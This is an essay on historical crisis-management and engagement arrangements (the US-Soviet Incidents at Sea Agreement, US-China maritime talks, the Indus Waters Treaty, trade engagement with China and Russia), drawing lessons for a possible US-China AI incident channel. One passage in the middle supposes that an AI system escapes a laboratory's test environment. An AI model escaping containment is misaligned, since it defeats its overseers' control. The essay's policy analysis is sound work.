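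Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward" and added, "We hope agreement on other more encompassing measures will follow." A treaty banning most nuclear tests did follow within seven weeks, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the hotline would have worked just as well without one. The American government had also wanted the link to stay narrow. According to FAS's *Hotline*, it thought leaders should generally keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

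### Collisions and near misses

In the 1940s and 1950s, Soviet forces shot at American aircraft that flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to gather intelligence. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites one estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in such incidents.

The danger then moved to the sea as the Soviet navy grew. Soviet spy ships that looked like trawlers followed American aircraft carriers, and warships on both sides tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber making close passes by the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The two countries had no way to settle these disputes between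 themselves. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), they took the more serious ones to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice, and the incidents continued.

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders give three reasons why it eventually did. Both governments had become more worried that an incident could escalate, and relations were improving. Soviet ships and aircraft were also by then watching American forces around the world, which left them as open to harassment as the Americans watching Soviet forces. A Soviet interpreter admitted privately that his admirals were nervous about young captains far from home who lacked the maturity or skill for such encounters.

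Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions and kept it "out of the political limelight" (Smith, *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*). The signing was more public, taking place in Moscow on 25 May 1972 during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leadership.

### What the navies agreed to do

Most of the rules concern what a captain or pilot may do near the other side's forces. Ships must stay well clear of each other and not disrupt the other side's formations. A ship spying on another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Nobody may simulate an attack, and *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) lists aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes among the forbidden acts. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships.

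The navies also use short codes to communicate at sea without a common language. According to FAS's *Incidents at Sea*, "UY2" means that a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that it has received a signal but not understood it. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

If a captain breaks the rules, the other navy complains through its naval attaché, the officer who represents it at the embassy. Delegations of officers meet once a year, alternating between the two countries, to review incidents and complaints. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or weapons, and at American insistence it leaves out encounters between submerged submarines.

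Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in May 1973, told his delegation not to posture and to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". When the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing, Weinel joked to the delegation's leader, Admiral Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev then told people around Washington that Weinel was an honest man. David Winkler, the agreement's leading historian, tells the story in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The first review also produced the agreement's only early extension, a protocol that forbids simulated attacks on merchant and other non-military ships.

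### Did it reduce incidents?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident between them.

The agreement may not explain all of the decline in incidents. Redden and Saunders note that incidents fell sharply from late 1968 through 1969, with no agreement in force, then rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held a huge exercise. The number of incidents evidently depended on how the navies were operating and on orders from above. Governments also tend to negotiate when conditions are unusually bad, so some improvement was likely even without an agreement. US-Soviet relations were also improving in 1972 for other reasons.

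The responses to particular complaints are better evidence than the totals. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". When the Soviets objected to the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, the Americans changed their procedures. But most of this evidence comes from Americans. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, complains that Winkler interviewed nearly every important American but used almost no Russian sources.

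### Three bad periods

In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Washington was already cancelling scientific meetings with Moscow, and senior officers considered postponing the annual review as well. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer dissuaded them by arguing that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate, and that the review was where the United States could seek redress for the incidents.

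The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but declined the lavish social programme outside the capital. The Soviet officers were somewhat hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews stayed austere for several years. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but its outings in 1981 included a home and garden store in Virginia.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's channel. The American commander in the Pacific summed up the message as "Cut it out" and said that "they did." At the 1984 review, the Soviet delegation was notably conciliatory.

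The agreement was weaker where the two sides disagreed about the law. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were exercising a claimed right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and the agreement covered only the high seas. According to McKinney, the American admiral at that summer's review agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative and recommended backing off. In a 1989 settlement, Moscow accepted the right of passage, and Washington implicitly accepted that it no longer had to demonstrate that right provocatively.

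Russia's wars in Ukraine have been the longest strain. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records that the navies still held their annual review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. Winkler wrote in May 2022 that the full-scale invasion could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but that the negotiators had designed them for this kind of tension. The rules are not always followed. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the water.

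### Copying is not widening

Eleven more NATO members, including Britain, France, West Germany and Turkey, eventually signed agreements with Moscow similar to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. In 2014, navies from around the Pacific, including China's and America's, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters. In gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, one person said the code was "not meant to bring world peace", and an analyst thought China wanted to keep it separate from territorial disputes.

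More countries were therefore cooperating, but on the same narrow subject. After agreeing not to aim guns at American ships, the Soviet Union agreed the same for British ships, which brought it no closer to an agreement on missiles or human rights.

Cooperation did widen a little. The 1973 protocol is a small case of functional spillover, because both sides had decided the rules would work better if they also protected merchant ships. In 1989 the two governments signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which applied similar ideas to land and air forces. But it came seventeen years after the naval agreement, when relations were improving quickly, so it fits poorly with Schmitter's test, which says that strain in the first task should cause the extension.

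In the late 1980s Moscow tried to widen the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement by proposing advance notice of large naval exercises, limits on their size and a ban on them in busy straits. Washington consistently refused, because it had the advantage at sea and relied on its navy far more than the Soviet Union did, so it would have given up more. It had also kept submarines out of the original agreement. The agreement worked well enough without these additions that neither navy had to reopen the question.

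### The Chinese version

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Naval officers meet to review the year, much as they did under the Soviet agreement, but the text is vaguer and has no detailed rules for ships. Redden and Saunders add that the Americans wanted practical procedures for avoiding collisions, while the Chinese wanted to discuss the larger political question of whether American spy ships and aircraft should be near China at all.

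On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. American officials at first struggled to get anyone in Beijing to answer their calls. Ordinary military contacts then stopped for more than a year, partly by the Pentagon's own decision, but officers still met under the 1998 agreement in September and December 2001.

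In 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, and two of them tried to snag the cable it was towing. These two were civilian boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. Redden and Saunders do not think better rules would have helped much. Rules against accidents work when neither side wants the risk, but China harassed American ships to make surveillance riskier and so discourage it. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more".

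Beijing has treated crisis channels the same way. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings and talks between defence officials, just as its forces began exercises that SIPRI's *Naval incident management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) calls unprecedented. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take the American defence secretary's call, although the ministries had agreed on a telephone link fifteen years earlier. Regular talks resumed only after the two presidents met that November.

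Talks between the American and Chinese militaries on crisis communication are going comparatively well now. At the September 2026 summit the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials met on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels. The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November, and disagreements inside the American administration were slowing it down, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

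The annual US-China maritime session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes its aim as carrying out the "important consensus" of the two heads of state. This is encouraging while the presidents get along, but it suggests that the meetings still depend on their relationship. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies kept meeting even when their leaders were barely on speaking terms.

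### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, after years of mediation by the World Bank. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from three western ones, on which India may build certain hydroelectric plants. Each country appoints an engineer to a joint commission, and disputes can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration. The treaty stayed in force through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999 but never led to wider cooperation. For more than sixty years, it was probably the best example of encapsulation between enemies.

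In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. India lacked the reservoirs to hold back much of the water right away, but it could immediately stop the commission's work and the regular exchange of river data. When floods threatened Pakistan that August, India sent warnings through its embassy as a humanitarian gesture, not as a treaty duty.

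On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague unanimously ruled that the Indus Waters Treaty "remains fully in force" and that India could not suspend it alone. *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague* (Hussain, 2026) reports that India took no part in the hearings and rejected the ruling at once. A neutral expert should rule on India's projects by July 2027, according to *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (Geo News, 2026). India had not changed its terms by 10 October, when *The river in between* (Business Standard, 2026) appeared. In Schmitter's terms, India's suspension of the treaty is spill-back. It is also capture, because whether engineers may discuss the river now depends on a dispute about terrorism.

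### Which features made the difference?

Sean Lynn-Jones, an American political scientist, called the naval agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. He emphasised the navies' shared interest in avoiding incidents, their direct professional contact and the lack of publicity. Winkler also stresses the attaché channel and the annual reviews, and believes a common bond between mariners helped. The Chinese and Indian cases allow only a rough check of these explanations, because the three agreements differ in many ways at once.

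| Feature | US–Soviet naval agreement | US–China maritime agreement | Indus Waters Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally exposed to harm | Roughly, by 1970 | No in 1998, closer now | No, India is upstream |
| Professionals in charge | Naval officers | Naval officers | Engineers |
| Low publicity | Yes, after the signing | Yes, except after incidents | No, in recent years |
| Separate from political disputes | Yes, even in 1980 | No | Yes for decades, not since 2025 |
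| Each side can see what the other does | Yes | Yes | Partly, with shared data |

Professional contact between navies and conduct that each side can observe cannot be enough to make an agreement last, since the American and Chinese navies have both and Beijing still cancelled meetings in 2022. Low publicity probably helps, but those meetings were obscure too.

Separation from political disputes fits all three cases best, but it is a nearly circular explanation, because it amounts to saying that an agreement survives crises when governments choose not to use it in them. The lawyer's advice in 1980 suggests why they might choose that. The United States had ships and crews at risk every day, and cancelling the review would have taken away the means of protecting them. The Soviet navy also wanted to keep the prestige of being the only Soviet service with such a relationship with an American counterpart.

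Exposure to harm therefore seems to matter most, though the Indus treaty shows that an unequal agreement can last a long time if the stronger side sees no reason to leave. Redden and Saunders expected in 2012 that China might become more interested in restraint over the next ten to fifteen years, as its navy grew and operated farther from home. That period is nearly over. China has commissioned three aircraft carriers and sends ships much farther from home, yet it cut off talks in 2022, so greater exposure has not been enough so far.

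Each navy could observe the other's conduct directly, an advantage that an AI incident channel would lack. An American captain could see and photograph a Soviet destroyer turning toward him. If an American AI system escaped from a laboratory's test environment, officials in Beijing might learn about it only if somebody in the United States chose to tell them.

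## Did engagement make China and Russia more liberal?

After the Cold War, American and German leaders hoped that trade and contact would make China and Russia more liberal, or at least more cooperative. This idea is known as the engagement thesis. By contrast, nobody expected the Incidents at Sea Agreement to change Soviet politics.

That claim has a strong form and a weak form, which need separate tests. The strong form is that trade and contact bring political liberalisation, meaning freer speech, independent courts and eventually competitive elections. The weak form is that they bring restraint abroad and cooperation on shared problems, whoever is in power. A government that joined arms control treaties while jailing more dissidents would be evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

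### From growth to reform

The strong form of the argument that engagement liberalizes a country depends on a chain of steps. Trade makes the country richer, and growth creates a middle class whose members own property and no longer depend on the state for their jobs. These people want secure rights and a say in how officials spend their taxes. The rulers eventually give way because repression would slow growth more than they are willing to accept.

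In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave academic support to the idea that growing richer makes countries democratic, by showing that richer countries were more often democracies. South Korea and Taiwan later seemed to confirm it, since both grew quickly under dictators and then held free elections. But in 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that wealth helped existing democracies survive but did little to end dictatorships. If they were right, Lipset's correlation was no reason to expect a richer China to democratise.

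In 1996 Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. In 2007 he revised his prediction, using the categories of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. He now expected China to be Partly Free by 2015 and Free by 2025.

Engagement is not a case of spillover, because it was supposed to work through millions of private decisions, without any joint task or joint body, and to produce a different kind of government rather than a wider agreement. An AI incident channel might conceivably produce spillover, but it will not create a middle class, as engagement was expected to. The record of engagement is therefore only indirect evidence about such a channel. It is more direct evidence about whether contact between unlike states makes their values converge.

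### What the politicians promised

President Clinton's *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000) contain nearly all of the reasoning that leads from engagement to liberalization. Clinton wanted Congress to give China permanent normal trade relations, the tariff terms that other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) received without a yearly review. China was going to join the WTO whatever Congress decided, so the vote only decided whether American companies would share the benefits.

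Clinton argued that WTO membership would remove the barriers protecting China's state industries, and that workers would leave those industries faster. State firms had supplied housing, schools and clinics as well as wages. Once people left, the government would no longer be "everyone's employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny all rolled into one", and would have fewer ways to control them. People with the power to realise their dreams, he said, "will demand a greater say". He also expected the internet to help. The number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he compared censoring the internet to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

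Clinton's main example was Shenyang, an industrial city where state factories were closing. After a large protest, the local government let residents vote in limited elections in which the party chose the candidates. A party official there said that letting the masses have a say would improve social control. Clinton thought the official would not be able to take that say away later.

Clinton also hedged, saying that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight and did not guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. But he believed membership would move China "faster and further in the right direction" than exclusion would.

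In his speech *Whither China* (2005), nearly four years after China joined the WTO, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick asked the country to become a "responsible stakeholder", one that helps to sustain the international system it profits from. Most of the speech reflects the weak form of the thesis. Zoellick wanted China to help with North Korea, Iran, terrorism and the crisis in Sudan, make its currency more flexible, and crack down on counterfeiting.

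Near the end he argued the strong form, with less hedging than Clinton. "Closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society", he said, because better-off Chinese would want a greater say in their future. He suggested that village elections might spread to counties and provinces. He said the United States could cooperate with China as it was "even as we work for the democratic China of tomorrow".

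Germany's version came closer to Mitrany's programme. Foreign minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier gave a speech in Yekaterinburg on 13 May 2008, six days after Dmitry Medvedev became president of Russia. *Time for a German-Russian Modernization Partnership* (2008) proposed practical joint work on energy efficiency, climate, health, ageing populations and vocational training, as well as courses for judges and lawyers. Russia was losing about 40% of its energy production on the way to the consumer, so German engineers and Russian households both stood to gain.

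Frank-Walter Steinmeier attached a political argument to this list. He said the Russian state could not modernise the country alone and would need a lively civil society, open debate and reliable courts. His planning staff called the approach *Annäherung durch Verflechtung*, roughly "rapprochement through interweaving". The phrase echoed "change through rapprochement", the slogan behind Ostpolitik, West Germany's policy of seeking better relations with the communist East in the 1960s and 1970s.

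Russian leaders encouraged these hopes. In Berlin that June, Medvedev said that the market economy and openness to the outside world made Russia's reforms irreversible, according to the text circulated by the United Nations (2008). Two months later Russian troops entered Georgia. Steinmeier did not give up hope. In his December *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Steinmeier on a pan-European security partnership* (2008), he drew a "direct path" from Ostpolitik to the fall of the Berlin Wall. In 2010 Medvedev told his diplomats to concentrate on "strengthening democratic and civil society institutions in Russia", according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Medvedev Moots Russia-Germany "Modernization Alliance"*.

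### Richer and less free

For most of its history, Freedom House has given each country two ratings, one for political rights and one for civil liberties, from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). The table lists these ratings alongside World Bank figures for output per person, rounded and in current dollars. It starts in 1992, Russia's first full year as an independent state. China's ratings were the same in 1990 as in 1992.

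| Year | China: rights, liberties | China: output per person | Russia: rights, liberties | Russia: output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 7, 7 | $370 | 3, 4 | $3,100 |
| 2000 | 7, 6 | $960 | 5, 5 | $1,800 |
| 2010 | 7, 6 | $4,600 | 6, 5 | $10,700 |
| 2018 | 7, 6 | $9,900 | 7, 6 | $11,300 |

China became more than twenty-five times richer on this measure, and its ratings improved by one point, but that improvement came before it joined the WTO. Russia became more than three times richer, and its ratings fell from the middle of the scale almost to the bottom.

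Freedom House also publishes a finer score out of 100, on which higher is freer. China fell from 15 in the 2017 edition to 9 in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, and Russia fell from 20 to 12. Meanwhile, output per person had risen to roughly $13,300 in China and $14,900 in Russia by 2024. Rowen's forecast was conditional on growth, and China grew, but Freedom House still rated it Not Free in 2015 and in 2025. China's score for political rights is now minus 2 out of 40, which is possible because Freedom House subtracts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory.

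A second dataset supports the same conclusion. V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to judge elections, courts, civil liberties and checks on the executive, and combines their answers into an index of liberal democracy from 0 to 1. For 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts Russia at 0.06, 162nd of 179 countries, and China at 0.04, 171st. The report also includes Russia on its watchlist of countries close to a new period of decline.

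The American score moved much more, dropping from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call this the largest annual decline in US history. The gap between the United States and China therefore shrank by about a quarter in one year, but nearly all of the change came from the American decline, not the Chinese liberalization that advocates of engagement had in mind.

### What the scores can show

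Clinton and Zoellick predicted that a richer and more open China would also become freer, and by every available rating it did not. The ratings are good evidence on this question. They rest on expert judgement, and experts can share a bias, but neither China nor Russia is close enough to a borderline for that to matter.

These scores can miss real changes, however. China was already close to the bottom in 1992, so its score could hardly fall, and a seven-point scale is too coarse to register modest changes. On that scale, China scored the same in 2005, when newspapers could sometimes expose local officials, as in 2018, when Xi Jinping had tightened control over the press and removed the limit on presidential terms. The scores also barely measure the private freedoms that Clinton talked about, and most Chinese people do now choose their own jobs and homes, as he expected. V-Dem also recalculates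 every past year with each release, so a researcher who copies numbers from successive reports may mistake changes in method for real trends.

The scores cannot show what engagement caused, because we don't know how China would have developed if the United States had shut it out. V-Dem's figures for 2025 do allow some rough comparisons. Cuba, which has been under an American embargo since the early 1960s, scores 0.06, the same as Russia. North Korea, probably the most isolated country in the world, scores 0.01. Vietnam, a one-party state that opened its economy much as China did, scores 0.10. Isolation evidently doesn't liberalise a country either. But this comparison has the same selection problem as the studies of rival states, since Washington mostly isolates governments that are already hostile or repressive.

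Authoritarian countries also usually stay authoritarian. According to Freedom House, 71% of the countries that were Not Free in 2005 have remained so. China's failure to liberalize therefore needs no special explanation and does not prove that trade held it back.

Russia is a harder case, because it lost freedoms it once had. But its ratings fell during the 1990s, when the economy was collapsing, and kept falling in the 2000s, when high oil prices made the country rich, so an effect of income is hard to find in either direction.

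China's economy and middle class grew, but the theory seems to have failed at the next step, when the middle class was expected to demand political change. Jie Chen surveyed residents of three large cities for *A Middle Class Without Democracy* (2013) and found that middle-class people cared about their individual rights but mostly did not want competitive elections. Support for elections was lowest among those who depended most on the state for jobs and status. The Communist Party also began admitting private business owners in 2001, so the people Clinton expected to make demands could gain influence by joining instead. China has more than a billion internet users, but it also has one of the world's most thorough systems of censorship.

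### Was liberalisation the aim?

In "The China Reckoning", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, the former American officials Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued that Washington had consistently overestimated its power to shape China. In their view, trade and diplomacy had not opened the country politically or economically, and American military power had not deterred it from challenging the United States in Asia. Both men later held senior posts in the Biden administration, so the article is a fair guide to what policymakers came to believe.

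Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, was quite receptive to Zoellick's idea at first, and his *What Does It Take for China to Be a "Responsible Stakeholder"?* credited the speech with reshaping the debate. But in *Getting China Wrong* (2022), he argues that the Communist Party understood what Americans hoped for and set out to prevent it. In his view, engagement made the problem worse because trade paid for the police, the censors and the navy.

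Alastair Iain Johnston, whose work on Chinese diplomats is discussed above, replied in 2019 that the critics had misdescribed the policy, since liberalisation was seldom its main aim. Officials mostly wanted China to join international institutions, open its markets and stop spreading weapons, and China did change its conduct in these areas. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, in 2004. It also cut its average tariff from around 40% in the early 1990s to about 10% in the mid-2000s.

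The documents of 2000 partly support Johnston. In *Assistant Secretary of State Roth May 9 Speech on China* (2000), the State Department's top official for East Asia gave the objective as a "strong, stable, prosperous and open China", which is not the same as a democratic one. In *Trade and American National Security* (2000), US trade representative Barshefsky told West Point cadets that China's entry to the WTO was a matter of national security. Clinton was seeking votes from members of Congress who objected to China's human rights record, which gave him a reason to emphasize political change.

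Still, Johnston probably understates how much the hope of liberalisation mattered. Clinton called the WTO agreement the best chance to bring about positive change in China since the 1970s. In 2005 Zoellick predicted that China's closed politics would end, although he had no vote to win. Even if liberalisation came second or third in officials' thinking, they used it to persuade people who would not have supported the policy on commercial grounds, and those people could fairly judge the policy by whether China liberalised.

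In *Breaking the Engagement* (2025), the China specialist David Shambaugh argues that the American coalition behind engagement fell apart mainly because China under Xi stopped developing in the direction the coalition expected. That fits the view that liberal hopes were holding the coalition together. Freedom House reports that the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid in 2025 and stopped condemning fraudulent elections abroad, and regards this as abandoning long-standing principles. If Freedom House is right, current US dealings with China, including those on AI, rest on the weak form alone.

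### How China answered Zoellick's list

Zoellick's speech is useful for testing the weak form because he asked for specific things. In December 2019, he said that the United States had largely integrated China by 2005, and that the open question was how China would use its influence.

| What Zoellick asked of China in 2005 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Help to disarm North Korea | It voted for UN sanctions between 2006 and 2017, then vetoed new ones in 2022 |
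| Take Iran's nuclear programme seriously | It voted for four rounds of UN sanctions by 2010 and joined the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Help to end the crisis in Darfur, Sudan | It pressed Sudan to accept peacekeepers in 2007 and sent military engineers |
| Let the currency adjust | The yuan rose by about a third against the dollar by the end of 2013 |
| Stop the theft of intellectual property | American complaints continued, and Washington cited them when it imposed tariffs in 2018 |
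| Explain its military build-up | It has not explained the rapid growth of its nuclear arsenal |
| Extend elections beyond the villages | It did not |

China did a good deal of what he asked on other countries' weapons and on the economy, less on its own military, and nothing on its political system. It is hard to say how much of this was due to engagement, because China had other reasons to act. A nuclear-armed North Korea is dangerous for China whether or not China trades with the United States, and a stronger yuan suited officials who wanted Chinese households to spend more.

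But most of the cooperation listed above took place before 2016, and part of it has been reversed as relations have worsened. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, a clear case of capture. China's economy was far more closely tied to America's in 2024 than in 1992, when China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so economic ties alone cannot explain cooperation.

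### Russian gas

Germany's gas trade with Moscow was a harder test of the weak form. The Soviet Union began piping gas to West Germany in 1973 and continued through the invasion of Afghanistan and the missile crisis of the early 1980s. Many Germans concluded that energy trade was safe from politics. The Nord Stream pipeline under the Baltic Sea opened in 2011, and in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, companies agreed to build a second one beside it. By 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports.

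Supporters of engagement with Russia argued that each side would have too much to lose from a breach, since Germany needed Russian gas and Russia needed the money. They could also point to some cooperation around 2010, when Russia signed the New START treaty limiting nuclear weapons, let NATO supplies cross its territory to Afghanistan, and voted for sanctions on Iran.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That spring, Germany resisted an embargo on Russian gas because its industry could not yet do without it. Over the summer Russia cut off most of Germany's gas, and in September explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes. Vladimir Putin may well have counted on Germany's reluctance to impose an embargo, although nobody outside the Kremlin can be sure. If he did, interdependence made the invasion look less risky to him.

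Few pairs of countries have had more contact than Russia and Ukraine. Russia was Ukraine's largest trading partner until 2014, and millions of families had members on both sides of the border. A defender of the weak form therefore gains little by pointing out that Russia attacked a third country rather than Germany, its trading partner.

Steinmeier, by then Germany's president, said in April 2022 that his support for Nord Stream 2 had clearly been a mistake. He said Germany had tried to maintain ties that Russia no longer believed in, despite warnings from its partners. He had also wrongly assumed that Putin would not accept his own country's ruin for the sake of an imperial delusion. Angela Merkel, chancellor from 2005 to 2021, refused to apologise. She said she had never thought trade would change Russia, but that it made sense to keep links with the world's second-largest nuclear power.

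Merkel's defence reasonably answers the charge of naivety about Russian democracy. It is weaker on whether the links restrained Russia, since they did not prevent the largest war in Europe since 1945, though they did not obviously cause it either. A Germany that bought its gas elsewhere would have been freer to respond, but it would have had no more influence over Putin's view of Ukraine.

### What is left of the thesis

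The strong form of the claim failed as a forecast for China and Russia. Its conditions were met and its dates have passed, yet both governments are more repressive than they were when Steinmeier spoke in Yekaterinburg. South Korea and Taiwan are still evidence that growth can lead to democracy, but they had been under American protection and had good reason to care what Washington thought of them.

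The weak form of the case for engagement combines two claims. The first is that economic ties restrain a government from war. Russia invaded Ukraine despite such ties, and it would be reckless to rely on them to prevent a war over Taiwan. The second, more modest claim is that an authoritarian government will cooperate on particular dangers when it sees an advantage, and this holds up fairly well. China helped put pressure on Iran and later stopped helping with North Korea, and it remained a dictatorship throughout.

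An AI agreement that relied only on this modest claim would have a reasonable chance of working for as long as both governments feared the same accidents. It would be unwise to sign one whose safety depended on China becoming more liberal.

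## Why does China's leadership suspect cooperation that aims to change it?

Decades before Clinton and Zoellick voiced the hope that engagement would change China, the Chinese Communist Party had noticed it. The Party calls this "peaceful evolution", an alleged Western plan to end its rule through contact and influence rather than war. An AI agreement needs Beijing's consent, so it matters how seriously the leadership takes this idea and whether it has kept China out of agreements that would have made the country safer.

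### What Dulles said and what Mao read

American officials did make the statements behind the idea. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson hoped that China's "democratic individualism" would reassert itself and throw off communist rule, according to The Scholar's Stage's *Maoist Echoes*. John Foster Dulles, who became Secretary of State in 1953, spoke more bluntly in the U.S. Department of State's *Address by the Secretary of State, San Francisco, June 28, 1957* (1957). He called communist rule in China "a passing and not a perpetual phase" and said Americans should do all they could to help it pass.

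Dulles added that he would accept trade, cultural exchange and even diplomatic relations if he thought they would hasten the end of Communist rule in China, but he opposed all three because he thought they would delay it. When the United States opened trade with China in the 1970s, a Chinese official who remembered this speech could reasonably suspect that the Americans still wanted to end Communist rule and had only changed their minds about how to do it.

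Dulles (1959), in *Statement by the Honorable John Foster Dulles, Secretary of State*, told senators that people educated enough to run a modern industrial state would probably come to want freedom and be able to get it. Clinton made a similar argument forty-one years later. Dulles also praised a new agreement on cultural and scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union, saying that visits could reduce miscalculation. An American negotiator might give the same reason for AI talks today, and might also share his hope for political change.

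Mao Zedong read Dulles closely. In November 1959 he had his secretary circulate three of Dulles's speeches to a small meeting of leaders in Hangzhou, with commentaries based on Mao's remarks. Dulles had said that giving up force meant peaceful "change", not keeping things as they were. Mao asked whom Dulles wanted to change, and answered that the United States "wants to keep its order and change our system".

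The story comes from Bo (1991), *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'*. Bo published it when the Party was again campaigning against peaceful evolution, so he had a motive to make Mao look farsighted, but some of his details do the opposite. Mao had known of such statements since 1953 and did not make an issue of them until he had fallen out with the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, and his own defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had criticised his economic policies. Bo concedes that Mao "erroneously" saw Peng's criticism as part of a joint attack by enemies at home and abroad. Mao therefore used the idea of peaceful evolution in the Party's internal quarrels from the start.

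### From Deng to Document No. 9

Deng Xiaoping took up the idea after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. That September he met Tsung-Dao Lee, a Chinese-American physicist who had helped more than 900 Chinese students do doctorates in North America. Deng told him that the West wanted turmoil in China and was trying to turn socialist countries capitalist by peaceful evolution (Deng 1989, *We Are Confident That We Can Handle China’s Affairs Well*). He also promised Lee that China would stay open to the outside world.

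In a November 1989 talk, *We Must Adhere To Socialism and Prevent Peaceful Evolution Towards Capitalism* (Deng 1989), Deng told a former president of Tanzania that the West was staging "a third world war without gunsmoke", and that national sovereignty was far more important than human rights. But he also said that the trouble in Eastern Europe had started from inside, and of China's own unrest, "We ourselves were partly to blame." Earlier that year, in *No One Can Shake Socialist China* (Deng 1989), he proposed the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include non-interference in other countries' internal affairs, as norms for a new international order.

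In April 2013, soon after Xi Jinping took power, the Party's General Office issued an internal directive known as Document No. 9. According to ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023), the directive lists seven "false ideological trends, positions, and activities", including constitutional democracy, universal values and civil society. ChinaFile's editors were unsure whether it expressed the view of the whole leadership or of one faction when they published a translation in *Document 9* (2013), but Xi's later policies have largely removed that doubt.

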